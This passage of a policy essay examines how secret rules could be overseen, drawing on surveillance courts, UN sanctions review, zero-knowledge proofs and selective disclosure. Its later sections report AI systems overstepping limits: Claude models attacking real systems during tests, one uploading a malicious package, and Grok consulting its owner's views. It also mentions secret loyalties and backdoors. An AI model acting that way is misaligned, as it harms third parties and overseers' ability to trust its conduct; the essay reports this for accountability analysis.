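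Defenders of review by cleared overseers can also point to abuses that it corrected without the public's knowledge. In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. For several months Judge Reggie Walton made the agency seek the court's approval for its searches. In 2011 another judge ruled part of the NSA's internet surveillance unconstitutional because it gathered tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and the agency changed its procedures.

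These are real successes, but in both cases the court acted on violations that the government had disclosed. Walton said in 2013 that the court lacked the means to investigate violations and had to rely on what the government told it. The record is good evidence that cleared judges can correct a government that reports its own mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they would catch one that hid them.

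### Legislators who may not speak

The intelligence committees of the US Congress date from the 1970s. Their members can question officials, demand documents and influence budgets, which gives them more power than the court to investigate on their own initiative. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall spent much of 2011 pressing for evidence that a programme collecting email records was useful, and the NSA ended it that year.

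Secrecy also makes these powers harder to use. According to Manes, members must often read documents in a secure room, without expert staff, and may be unable to discuss them even with colleagues. After a 2003 briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote a letter to the vice president by hand and kept a copy in a safe. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was.

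In March 2013 Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so without revealing classified information. Either chamber of Congress can vote to publish such information, though apparently neither has ever done so. A legislator who objects to secret law must therefore win votes from colleagues whose constituents don't know there is a problem.

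### Special advocates

Surveillance judges and legislators do not represent the accused. Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates to do this in some cases, at first for people the government wanted to deport on secret evidence. A special advocate is a barrister with security clearance who reads the evidence and argues for the accused in closed hearings. After reading it, she normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with him, even to ask where he was on a day when the evidence places him in Paris.

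In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order must be told enough of the case against him to give his advocate effective instructions. Control orders could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. The government then revoked some orders instead of disclosing more. The public had no way to tell whether the evidence was too sensitive to disclose or too weak to support the orders.

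Data centre owners could have special advocates too, and an advocate with technical advice could ask whether a meter reading had an innocent explanation. But advocates, like judges, depend on honest disclosure. In 2025 the British security service MI5 had to apologise for giving false evidence to several courts in a case about an informant accused of abusing his partner. MI5 had said it never confirmed to a BBC reporter that the man was its informant. Secret hearings had not exposed this falsehood before the reporter disproved it with his notes and a recording.

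### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council has already faced these questions globally. After the attacks of 2001, it added many names to a list of people linked to al-Qaida, and every member state had to freeze the assets of those listed. A state could propose listing someone based on intelligence that the person never saw, and the person had no hearing. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, joined the list in October 2001 and challenged the freeze in the EU's courts.

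In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to Yassin Kadi, because he had never learned the evidence against him and so could not defend himself. The court had no power over the Security Council's list. But European banks froze accounts because of the EU regulation, so the judgment could have left a gap in the sanctions.

In December 2009, while the litigation was still under way, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The Ombudsperson gathers information from states, talks to the petitioner and reports to the committee that keeps the list. Since 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. The committee never overruled the first Ombudsperson in her five years. Kadi came off the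 list in October 2012 after such a review. In July 2013 the European court ruled for him again, holding that judges must be able to check that at least one of the stated reasons has enough evidence behind it.

The Ombudsperson still sees only the classified material that states choose to share, and the office covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post, resigned in 2021 over its lack of institutional independence.

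Kadi won because the UN Security Council needed European governments to carry out its sanctions. If an enforcer could cut off a site's power itself, a court that ruled against it would have no implementing law to annul.

### The American framework for testing AI models

The United States has a current dispute over secret rules. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the non-profit's lawsuit for the records, President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to create a classified process for deciding which AI models are advanced enough to need review, and a voluntary framework for early access to those models. Under the framework, developers give the government up to 30 days' access before anyone else, and "trusted partners" get the models before the general public.

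Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two of its models worldwide. The department relied on export controls, which no one had used against an AI model before. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

In August an official said the framework was finished and unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages that the government released in September with nearly everything of interest blacked out. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld another 60 pages in full, including the seven-page framework, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".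 The exemption the government cited covers only properly classified records, so either someone classified the framework after August or the official was wrong.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The classified benchmark is a method, since a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold, and Protect Democracy does not ask for it. Twenty-eight of the withheld records identify trusted partners, whose names the government says come from confidential customer lists. These names are secret facts, though withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking for favouritism. Withholding the framework's text is much harder to defend. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

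A voluntary framework may not count as law, and Rudesill's definition covers only rules that require compliance. But after the June directive, a developer could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. Manes proposes five tests of how troubling a secret law is, and the framework does badly on most of them:

| Manes's test | The framework |
|---|---|
| How much it affects people outside government | It influences when companies release models and who gets them first |
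| How far it departs from what people would expect | The June order gave an outline, but the government has not named a statute that authorises it |
| How much detail is public | The outline only |
| How long the secrecy will last | No known end date |
| How few people know | Some AI companies have seen it, but Protect Democracy says that Congress had not by September |

The secrecy may also make the framework less effective. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know little about. Even companies that were briefed may be unsure whether the framework covers their models, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of the "state-of-the-art" models it applies to. Companies that have read the text could criticise it in public, but they need the government's goodwill for their next release.

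### Who would grant clearance globally?

National governments decide who may see their secrets, and they can use this power against critics. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the security clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's campaign. A federal judge struck down the order in May. If a global enforcer granted clearances, its overseers would have no judge to protect them in this way. Member states should therefore appoint and vet the overseers themselves. The enforcer could have a limited right to object, perhaps to one in ten nominees, and would have to give reasons that the other member states can read.

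Overseers from rival states would be harder to capture as a group than overseers from a single state, and they might catch mistakes that allies miss. In February 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were forgeries, after American and British officials had repeated the uranium claim for months.

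However, states that supply intelligence often restrict its use. In 2008 the same agency was questioning Iran about intelligence on suspected weapons work but was not allowed to give Iran copies of much of it. Iran called the material fabricated. The inspectorate would have less excuse for such restrictions because most of its evidence would come from its own meters. It could refuse to close a site when the only evidence is intelligence that the overseers are not allowed to see.

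Each additional overseer might also leak. Suppose each independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing a secret. With 15 overseers, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or 14 per cent, in the first year and 78 per cent over ten years. With three, it is 26 per cent over ten years. Fifteen overseers would be acceptable for a list of next week's inspections, which soon loses its value. Even three may be too many for a method of building a dangerous model cheaply, particularly as an overseer might deliberately give it to her own government.

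Overseers could examine such a method on the inspectorate's premises without taking copies, and see only the parts they need to judge the closure. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a skilled person can remember an important idea. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, suggest using cryptographic proofs to show, without revealing the records, that officials followed the rules.

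### Secrets with an expiry date

Automatic declassification would let the public check the overseers' work later. Rudesill proposes that secret laws should expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years (Scholars Strategy Network, 2016). He would also forbid secret laws from creating crimes, let Congress see all of them, and notify the public whenever officials make a new one. Under a four-year limit, the 2006 reading of Section 215 would have become public in 2010, the year before Congress renewed the law with most members unaware of that reading. Four years is too long for the AI framework. Protect Democracy argues that information about it could go stale within weeks because developers release new models so often.

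An enforcer's secrets would need different release dates. The inspectorate could publish a list of inspected sites as soon as the inspections end. Within a year of closing a site, it could publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed. An informant's identity may need to stay secret for life. Instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction are never safe to publish unless a defence against it appears. Interpretations of the enforcer's mandate should be public from the start because they are law.

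Disclosure deadlines also tend to slip when the body that holds the secrets can extend them. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president certified that continued secrecy was necessary. Presidents Trump and Biden postponed some releases, and thousands of pages remained fully or partly secret until 2025.

A global enforcer that held the only copies of its records could postpone disclosure indefinitely. To prevent this, it could give encrypted copies to ten states and split the decryption key among them so that any seven could open the records on the agreed date. To keep a record closed, the enforcer would then need to persuade at least four states to withhold their parts of the key. Because seven states could also open the records early, the most dangerous recipes should stay out of the shared archive, and the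 public would have to rely on the few overseers who had seen them.

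## Proving that secret rules were followed

Cleared overseers can read the inspectorate's secrets, but everyone else has to take their word for what they found. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspectorate could convince anyone that a statement about a secret record is true without revealing anything else about the record.

### Convincing people without showing them

Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Her friend Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and holds them out again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

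Cryptographers require such a proof to have three properties. Completeness means Ann can convince Ben if her claim is true, soundness means she will almost certainly fail if it is false, and zero knowledge means Ben learns nothing except that the claim is true. This proof is zero knowledge because Ben already knows whether he swapped the balls, so he could have written down all of Ann's answers himself.

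The game convinces only Ben. Someone who watched a video of it might suspect that the two players had agreed on the swaps beforehand. An enforcer has to convince millions of people who can't all take a turn, so it would use a version in which the prover calculates each challenge by hashing what it has already written. The prover then can't choose challenges that suit it, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

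Now suppose the inspectorate has a secret rule *R* for recognising a forbidden training run from a site's electricity use. In January it publishes a commitment to the rule, *c*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*R*, *r*). In June it records a site's meter readings *x* and publishes a commitment to them, *c*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*x*, *s*). It then closes the site and proves that it knows *R*, *r*, *x* and *s* such that

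*c*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*R*, *r*), *c*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*x*, *s*) and *R*(*x*) = "close".

Outsiders learn that the rule fixed in January required the closure, given the readings recorded in June. Evaders learn this too, but it doesn't help them disguise a run. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in ordinary regulation in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. An agency that discloses its algorithms risks making them easy to circumvent.

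### Auditing secret law

Goldwasser and Park designed a system of this kind for the American surveillance court, where the rules as well as the cases may be secret. Officials post commitments to their records on a public blockchain, which prevents backdating. They add short proofs, which anyone can check, that the hidden records obey the hidden rules. The design also makes officials account for records they delete. In one variant, an agency has to pay a fee that depends on what a secret record contains, such as a fine for breaking a regulation, while the record stays private. Such a fine would affect a global enforcer only if someone else held the money.

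The paper opens with a parable by Kafka about a people whose nobles keep the laws secret. The people are convinced that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but find it painful to be ruled by laws they do not know. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the nobles follow the laws, which the people already believe.

### Auditing secret court orders

Frankle and colleagues built and timed parts of a similar system for a more ordinary kind of secrecy. American police can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a customer's data, and the judge often seals the order. Under the proposed system, each party posts something to a public log:

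| Party | What it posts | What the designers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order and the date the seal expires | Follows the procedure, but may forget to unseal orders and should not see other courts' cases |
| Police or prosecutor | A commitment to the data request and a proof that it matches an order | May forge or alter orders |
| Company | A commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that the order covered all of it | May hand over too much and hide this |
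| Public | Nothing | May include criminals looking for clues |

The suspicion of the police has some basis. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced the proof.

A proof that points to one particular order can reveal details such as which judge approved the request and when. The police can instead prove that their request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without showing which. In the researchers' tests, each proof was only 287 bytes long, took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to produce, and took about a third of a second at most to check.

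These proofs have a weakness that matters more for an enforcer than for a court. Someone must generate a set of keys before the system can be used, and anyone who keeps the random numbers behind those keys can later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues would have several respected institutions generate the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its share. An enforcer should have rival states generate the keys, or use a newer kind of proof based on hash functions, which needs no such secret.

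The courts would also publish statistics, such as how many orders they issued against Google, without any judge revealing her own figures. They would do this by secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from data that each keeps private. Suppose three judges issued 4, 7 and 2 orders. Each splits her number into three random-looking shares that add up to it if she keeps only the last three digits, and sends one share to each of three servers:

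| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 812 | 305 | 887 | 004 |
| Judge B | 120 | 666 | 221 | 007 |
| Judge C | 450 | 091 | 461 | 002 |
| Server's total | 382 | 062 | 569 | 013 |

Each server receives one column of numbers that are meaningless on their own and publishes only the total. Together, the three totals give the correct count of 13 orders. The real design has twelve servers, one for each regional appeals court, and a judge's figure stays private as long as at least one of them is honest.

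The United States has about 900 federal judges. In a simulation on a single computer, the twelve servers added up the figures of 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds, whereas 300 judges calculating directly with one another took nearly eight minutes. Counting the judges who had issued more than a certain number of orders took tens of minutes in large tests, which is acceptable for a report published once or twice a year. Frankle and colleagues warn against publishing much more often, because a total that rises by one on the day of a raid reveals which case the new order belongs to.

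An inspectorate could use the same method to publish how many closures rested on a single informant. But the method only guarantees that the figures entered are added correctly. If a regional office enters 3 instead of 30, the total will be wrong and nobody will know, unless the office must also prove that its figure matches its committed records.

The system also relies on judges to record their orders faithfully. That is reasonable for American courts because the judges are independent of the police. An inspectorate that approves its own closures has no equivalent to these judges, so member states would have to appoint a separate panel to approve the closures.

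### Hidden lists

Some enforcers match what people do against a secret list. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos that customers uploaded to its iCloud service with a hidden list of known images of child abuse. Critics feared that a government would make Apple add political images, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer described three ways to let the public check such a list without seeing it:

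- The service proves that outside groups, such as child-protection organisations in several countries, have approved the list.
- It proves that a particular lawful image, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on the list.
- It guarantees that users whose innocent pictures were flagged eventually find out.

The second check works for images that are plainly lawful. It would be dangerous if anyone could ask about any image, because an offender could submit his own collection and see which images the service could not prove were absent from the list. An inspectorate could likewise prove that its watch list omits every newspaper on a published register, but it could not offer the same proof to every data centre that asked. Scheffler and her co-authors accept that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list.

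Companies that make DNA to order need to refuse orders for the genes of dangerous viruses, but a complete list of hazards might tell an attacker what to build. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Carsten Baum and colleagues described in 2024, hides the list from the companies and the customers' orders from the servers that help screen them. It checks pieces of DNA as short as 30 letters. Several servers each hold part of a secret key *k*. To check a piece *x*, the company picks a random number *b* and sends the servers *H*(*x*)<sup>*b*</sup>, which disguises *x*. Together they return *H*(*x*)<sup>*bk*</sup>. The company removes *b* to get *H*(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup> and looks for it in a database that stores every hazard in the same scrambled form.

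Baum and colleagues tried the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real manufacturers. An evader who can place orders can still learn about the secret list by testing guesses and seeing which are refused, but every guess must go through the servers, which can limit how many she makes. The scheme protects the list much better than it protects the public from whoever writes it. Someone could add a harmless gene to block a rival's research, and the encryption would hide the addition.

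### Warheads

Inspectors verifying a disarmament treaty want to know that the object a country is about to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead, but the country will not let them examine the design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge proof for this in a 2014 paper in *Nature*. Inspectors first pick a reference warhead, for instance from a missile on active duty, where the country is unlikely to keep a fake. They then test whether the object to be dismantled is identical to it.

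A beam of neutrons passes through each object to a set of detectors. Ordinarily the pattern of counts would give inspectors a rough picture of the design. To prevent this, the country secretly gives each detector a starting count that, added to the number of neutrons it expects there, makes 1,000. If it expects 300 neutrons to reach a detector, it starts that detector at 700. With a genuine warhead, every detector finishes near 1,000, so the counts don't reveal the design.

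The country could cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set goes behind which object, much as Ben decides whether to swap the balls. If the set made for the fake ends up behind the reference warhead, uneven counts expose the fraud. A fake has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each round, and so about a 3 per cent chance of surviving five. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and other colleagues showed with real neutrons that the method could tell apart different arrangements of metal cubes without revealing the arrangements.

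Unlike the cryptographic systems above, which rely on records that somebody typed in, this proof concerns a physical object. The inspectors stand next to the warhead during the measurement. Critics of an enforcer would need similar access to its meters.

### What proofs about large AI models cost

If the inspectorate's secret rule is an AI model, the proof has to cover billions of multiplications. Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cited a general-purpose method that needed about 44 minutes for each token produced by a model with 7 billion weights.

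Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a given response. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described another for models whose weights are public. A third system, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, proves how well a committed model does on a test. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected costs for older systems, including zkLLM, which proves outputs, and VeriLoRA, which proves single steps of fine-tuning. The hardware and security levels differ, so the comparison is rough:

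| System | Size of model | Time to produce the proof | Multiple of the ordinary computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Not given |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | About 72 to 94 |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token test, main operations only | Not given |
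| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds for one training step | About 1,000 |

The FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), which also reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

An inspectorate could afford to prove every score its model produces. If the model read a 4,096-token report on each of 5,000 sites every day, the proofs would cost $320 a day at Sable's price of 6.4 cents each, and would occupy six graphics processors. Proving how the model was trained could cost far more. If a whole training run cost 1,000 times as much to prove as to carry out, as single steps do in VeriLoRA, a $1 million run would cost $1 billion to prove.

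However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, and the inspectorate would publish that many in four days. FlashProve hides the weights, and one processor could prove 5,000 shorter reports of 1,024 tokens in about 13 hours. But according to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, which would be enough for a verdict such as "inspect" but not for a page of reasons.

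Ordinary AI hardware doesn't always round numbers the same way, so both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and their proofs apply only to that version. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the 32-billion-weight model and its whole-number version gave the same most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. The inspectorate would therefore have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, such as closing a data centre, because the proofs wouldn't cover decisions made with the original.

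If the weights stay hidden, a proof could show a site owner that the committed model gave her report a score of 0.93, without giving evaders a copy of the model to practise on. She could not try the report again under another country's name, but auditors could. Liang and colleagues describe a system in which the developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. They suggest measuring fairness as the difference between a model's results on two sets of questions. Auditors could submit the same site reports under two countries' names and get a proof of the difference without seeing the weights.

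This would catch a crude bias but not a backdoor with a secret trigger. When the faction that planted the backdoor used it, the inspectorate could still prove that the committed model had produced the result.

Mistakes in the proof software are another risk. FlashProve's designers proved its security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

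### Valid proofs of bad decisions

Suppose the inspectorate closes a newspaper's data centre and publishes a valid proof that it followed its secret rule. That rule might be "close any site that the director considers a threat". The director's opinion then counts as a fact of the case, so any closure the director wants will comply with the rule.

Outsiders can test for a rule this broad without reading it. The inspectorate would commit to the rule, a group of states would choose 300 ordinary sites at random, and the inspectorate would prove how many of them the rule would close. If it would close none, the states can be 95 per cent confident that the rule would close fewer than about 1 per cent of such sites. The director's opinion would have to be fixed before the states chose, or the director could approve of all 300. The test would almost certainly miss a rule that singled out one newspaper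 by its meter's serial number.

Somebody therefore has to read the rule. Cleared overseers could do this once and sign the commitment, just as outside groups would approve the image list. A proof would then show that each closure followed the rule they had signed, so they would no longer need to check thousands of cases themselves. Whether the rule is fair would still depend on their judgement. If they approve one that closes sites in poor countries on half the evidence it requires elsewhere, the proofs will be just as valid. A rule in the form of an AI model is even harder to review, because the overseers can't tell from its weights what it will do.

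A proof that the inspectorate followed its rule doesn't show that the readings were true. If an official rigs a meter to show a forbidden run, the inspectorate can still prove that its rule required a closure on those readings. States that hold their own commitments to the readings can insist that the proof use the same figures, but this doesn't help if the meter was rigged, because those figures are already false.

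Proofs are more useful against favouritism than these failures suggest. A system that requires proofs only for closures would miss an ignored alert about a laboratory the inspectorate favours. The rules could instead require the inspectorate to post a proof for each of the 5,000 sites every day, with the verdicts hidden, and to publish the total number of alerts. If it skipped the laboratory, others could see that a proof was missing. If 12 sites triggered alerts in a month, the inspectorate would also have to prove that a visit followed each one. It could still send a corrupt inspector, but more people would have to take part in the deception.

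An owner whose site has closed is in a weaker position. She may have an innocent explanation for the pattern in her electricity use, perhaps a faulty cooling system, but she doesn't know that the rule tests for that pattern. The proof shows that the inspectorate applied its rule correctly. To argue that the rule gave the wrong result for her site, she would need a special advocate who has read the rule.

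## Selective disclosure and transparency for show

A valid proof covers only the records that the inspectorate includes in it. An enforcer can therefore practise selective disclosure, withholding whatever would embarrass it. Economists have argued that this should not work, because readers will draw their own conclusions from what is missing.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers will assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. Suppose the inspectorate has five regional offices, and appeals overturn 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent of their closures. Each office may publish its figure or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. If all five stay silent, critics will assume the average, 6 per cent, so the two best offices gain by publishing. The other three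 then average 8 per cent, so the office with 6 per cent publishes too. The last two average 9 per cent, so the office with 8 per cent also publishes. Only the worst office is still silent, and critics can infer that its figure is 10 per cent. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked reliably, nobody would need to force an enforcer to disclose anything.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another, who then guessed it. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory the guesser should treat a hidden number as a 1, but the first players showed high numbers and hid low ones, and this paid off because many guessers were not suspicious enough. The players who hid numbers predicted the guesses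 accurately on average, so they were knowingly exploiting the guessers' mistake.

The guessers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. An enforcer's critics would seldom get any, because they would not find out what the withheld files contained. Rival governments would probably be warier than volunteers in a laboratory, but newspaper readers might not be. A VoxEU column about voluntary disclosure argues that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. The inspectorate's mandate could do this by requiring a list of every withheld file, with a running total.

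### How legitimate secrets hide abuses

Even a perfectly suspicious reader has trouble when some of the secrets are legitimate. Suppose that 10 of every 100 files show an abuse and that the inspectorate always withholds those. If it could safely publish all 90 clean files, every withheld file would be abusive. But if 30 per cent of the clean files must stay classified, perhaps because they name informants, it withholds 27 clean files along with the 10 abusive ones. The probability that a withheld file is abusive is then

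10/(10 + 27) ≈ 27 per cent.

If only 3 per cent of clean files must stay classified, the probability is 10/(10 + 2.7), or about 79 per cent.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye made a similar point about companies in 1985. Investors can't be sure whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so silence hurts the manager less than Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies. An enforcer would have a better excuse, security, and could make it more effective by classifying harmless files. If it withheld 70 per cent of the clean files, the probability that a withheld file was abusive would fall to 14 per cent.

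Critics can't do this calculation because they don't know the true rate of abuse. But if they have a complete count of the files, they can work out the largest number that could be abusive. That number is 37 in 100 when the inspectorate withholds 37, and 13 when it withholds 13. A strict limit on classification therefore protects the public somewhat even if nobody reads the withheld files.

### Publishing part of a system

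On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that recommends posts to its users. Readers soon found lines that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. The company said it had used these labels only for statistics, and deleted them the same day. It had left out the trained models, the data they learned from and the code for advertising and safety, so outsiders could not run the system to see which posts it favoured.

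The release also could not settle the most serious complaint about the system. In February, the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts did worse than one by President Biden. Code published at the end of March does not show what was running in February.

X published the code of a newer system in January 2026. The system predicts how likely a user is to like, answer, share or block a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. X withheld the weights for security reasons. Without them, readers can't tell from the formula whether the system gives a large weight to replies, which would favour posts that start arguments, or to likes, which would favour posts that people enjoy.

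X now belongs to the same business as xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. In May 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and began publishing its prompts. In July the published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line, and later said that an update had made Grok follow some old instructions for 16 hours. Someone who read the published line might have expected ruder answers, but would hardly have expected praise for Hitler.

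That same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about politics, though its prompt did not tell it to. xAI said that this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its developer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites this kind of behaviour as one reason for concern. Publishing the prompts had some value because anyone could see when xAI added or removed a line, but how a model responds to a prompt depends on its weights.

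Companies can be open about one thing and secretive about most others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. xAI, despite its published prompts, tied for last place with 14. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their models but scored only 32 and 26. IBM scored 95, so commercial secrecy doesn't explain all the low scores. IBM mainly sells to other businesses, and such companies were much more open than the rest, possibly because their customers can insist on it. A global enforcer would have no customers to put that kind of pressure on it.

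The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41, down 17 points in a year. The index had also raised its standards, so the drop exaggerates how much companies had changed. A better sign of growing reluctance is that only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent laws also increasingly favour private disclosure over publication.

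If unravelling had occurred, companies with decent records would have rushed to submit reports. The index gives no points for silence, which is meant to make up for readers' lack of suspicion. An outside body could score an enforcer the same way, but such a score measures how much an organisation discloses, not how well it behaves.

### Who chooses what outsiders see

Admissions that hurt the discloser deserve more trust than boasts. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. After its competitor OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched some 141,000 test runs and found three. This looks a little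 like unravelling, because one company's admission makes another's silence more suspicious. A global enforcer would have no competitor whose admissions could pressure it to disclose.

Outsiders can be confident that these incidents happened, since no company would invent them, but they could not conclude that there had been no others. Anthropic had tried to search every relevant run in which a model might have reached the internet, but it missed a set of them. It discovered those runs in August, while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

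Finding all four again is limited evidence that the search was thorough. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. These four may also have been easier to find than any remaining incidents, since earlier searches had already found them.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the models had apparently attacked real targets while believing the targets were part of a simulation, which made the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had rerun parts of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Even when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and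 its behaviour reckless. Readers of the July report had therefore learned what happened but not why. The company corrected itself, published the transcript of the incident, and agreed to let METR investigate with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods, none of which an enforcer intent on deceiving people would do.

A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and reaching data that was supposed to require a fee. The report includes only cases "identified to date" and doesn't name the organisations involved, some of them US government agencies. Anthropic gives good reasons for withholding the names. Publishing them might expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and the organisations had asked it not to. But without the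 names, outsiders can't ask the organisations whether the impact was minimal, as Anthropic says.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos 5 and published the results in August. In 9 of its 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. But critics know that it covers all 43 runs. They can't calculate a comparable rate from Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

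### Whether omissions show

An outside review adds little if the organisation under review can quietly suppress it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic redact any passage or veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows, and they might never learn that it had blocked a harsher one.

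METR had better terms for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers must still trust METR's judgement, but they know how much of the evidence they are missing.

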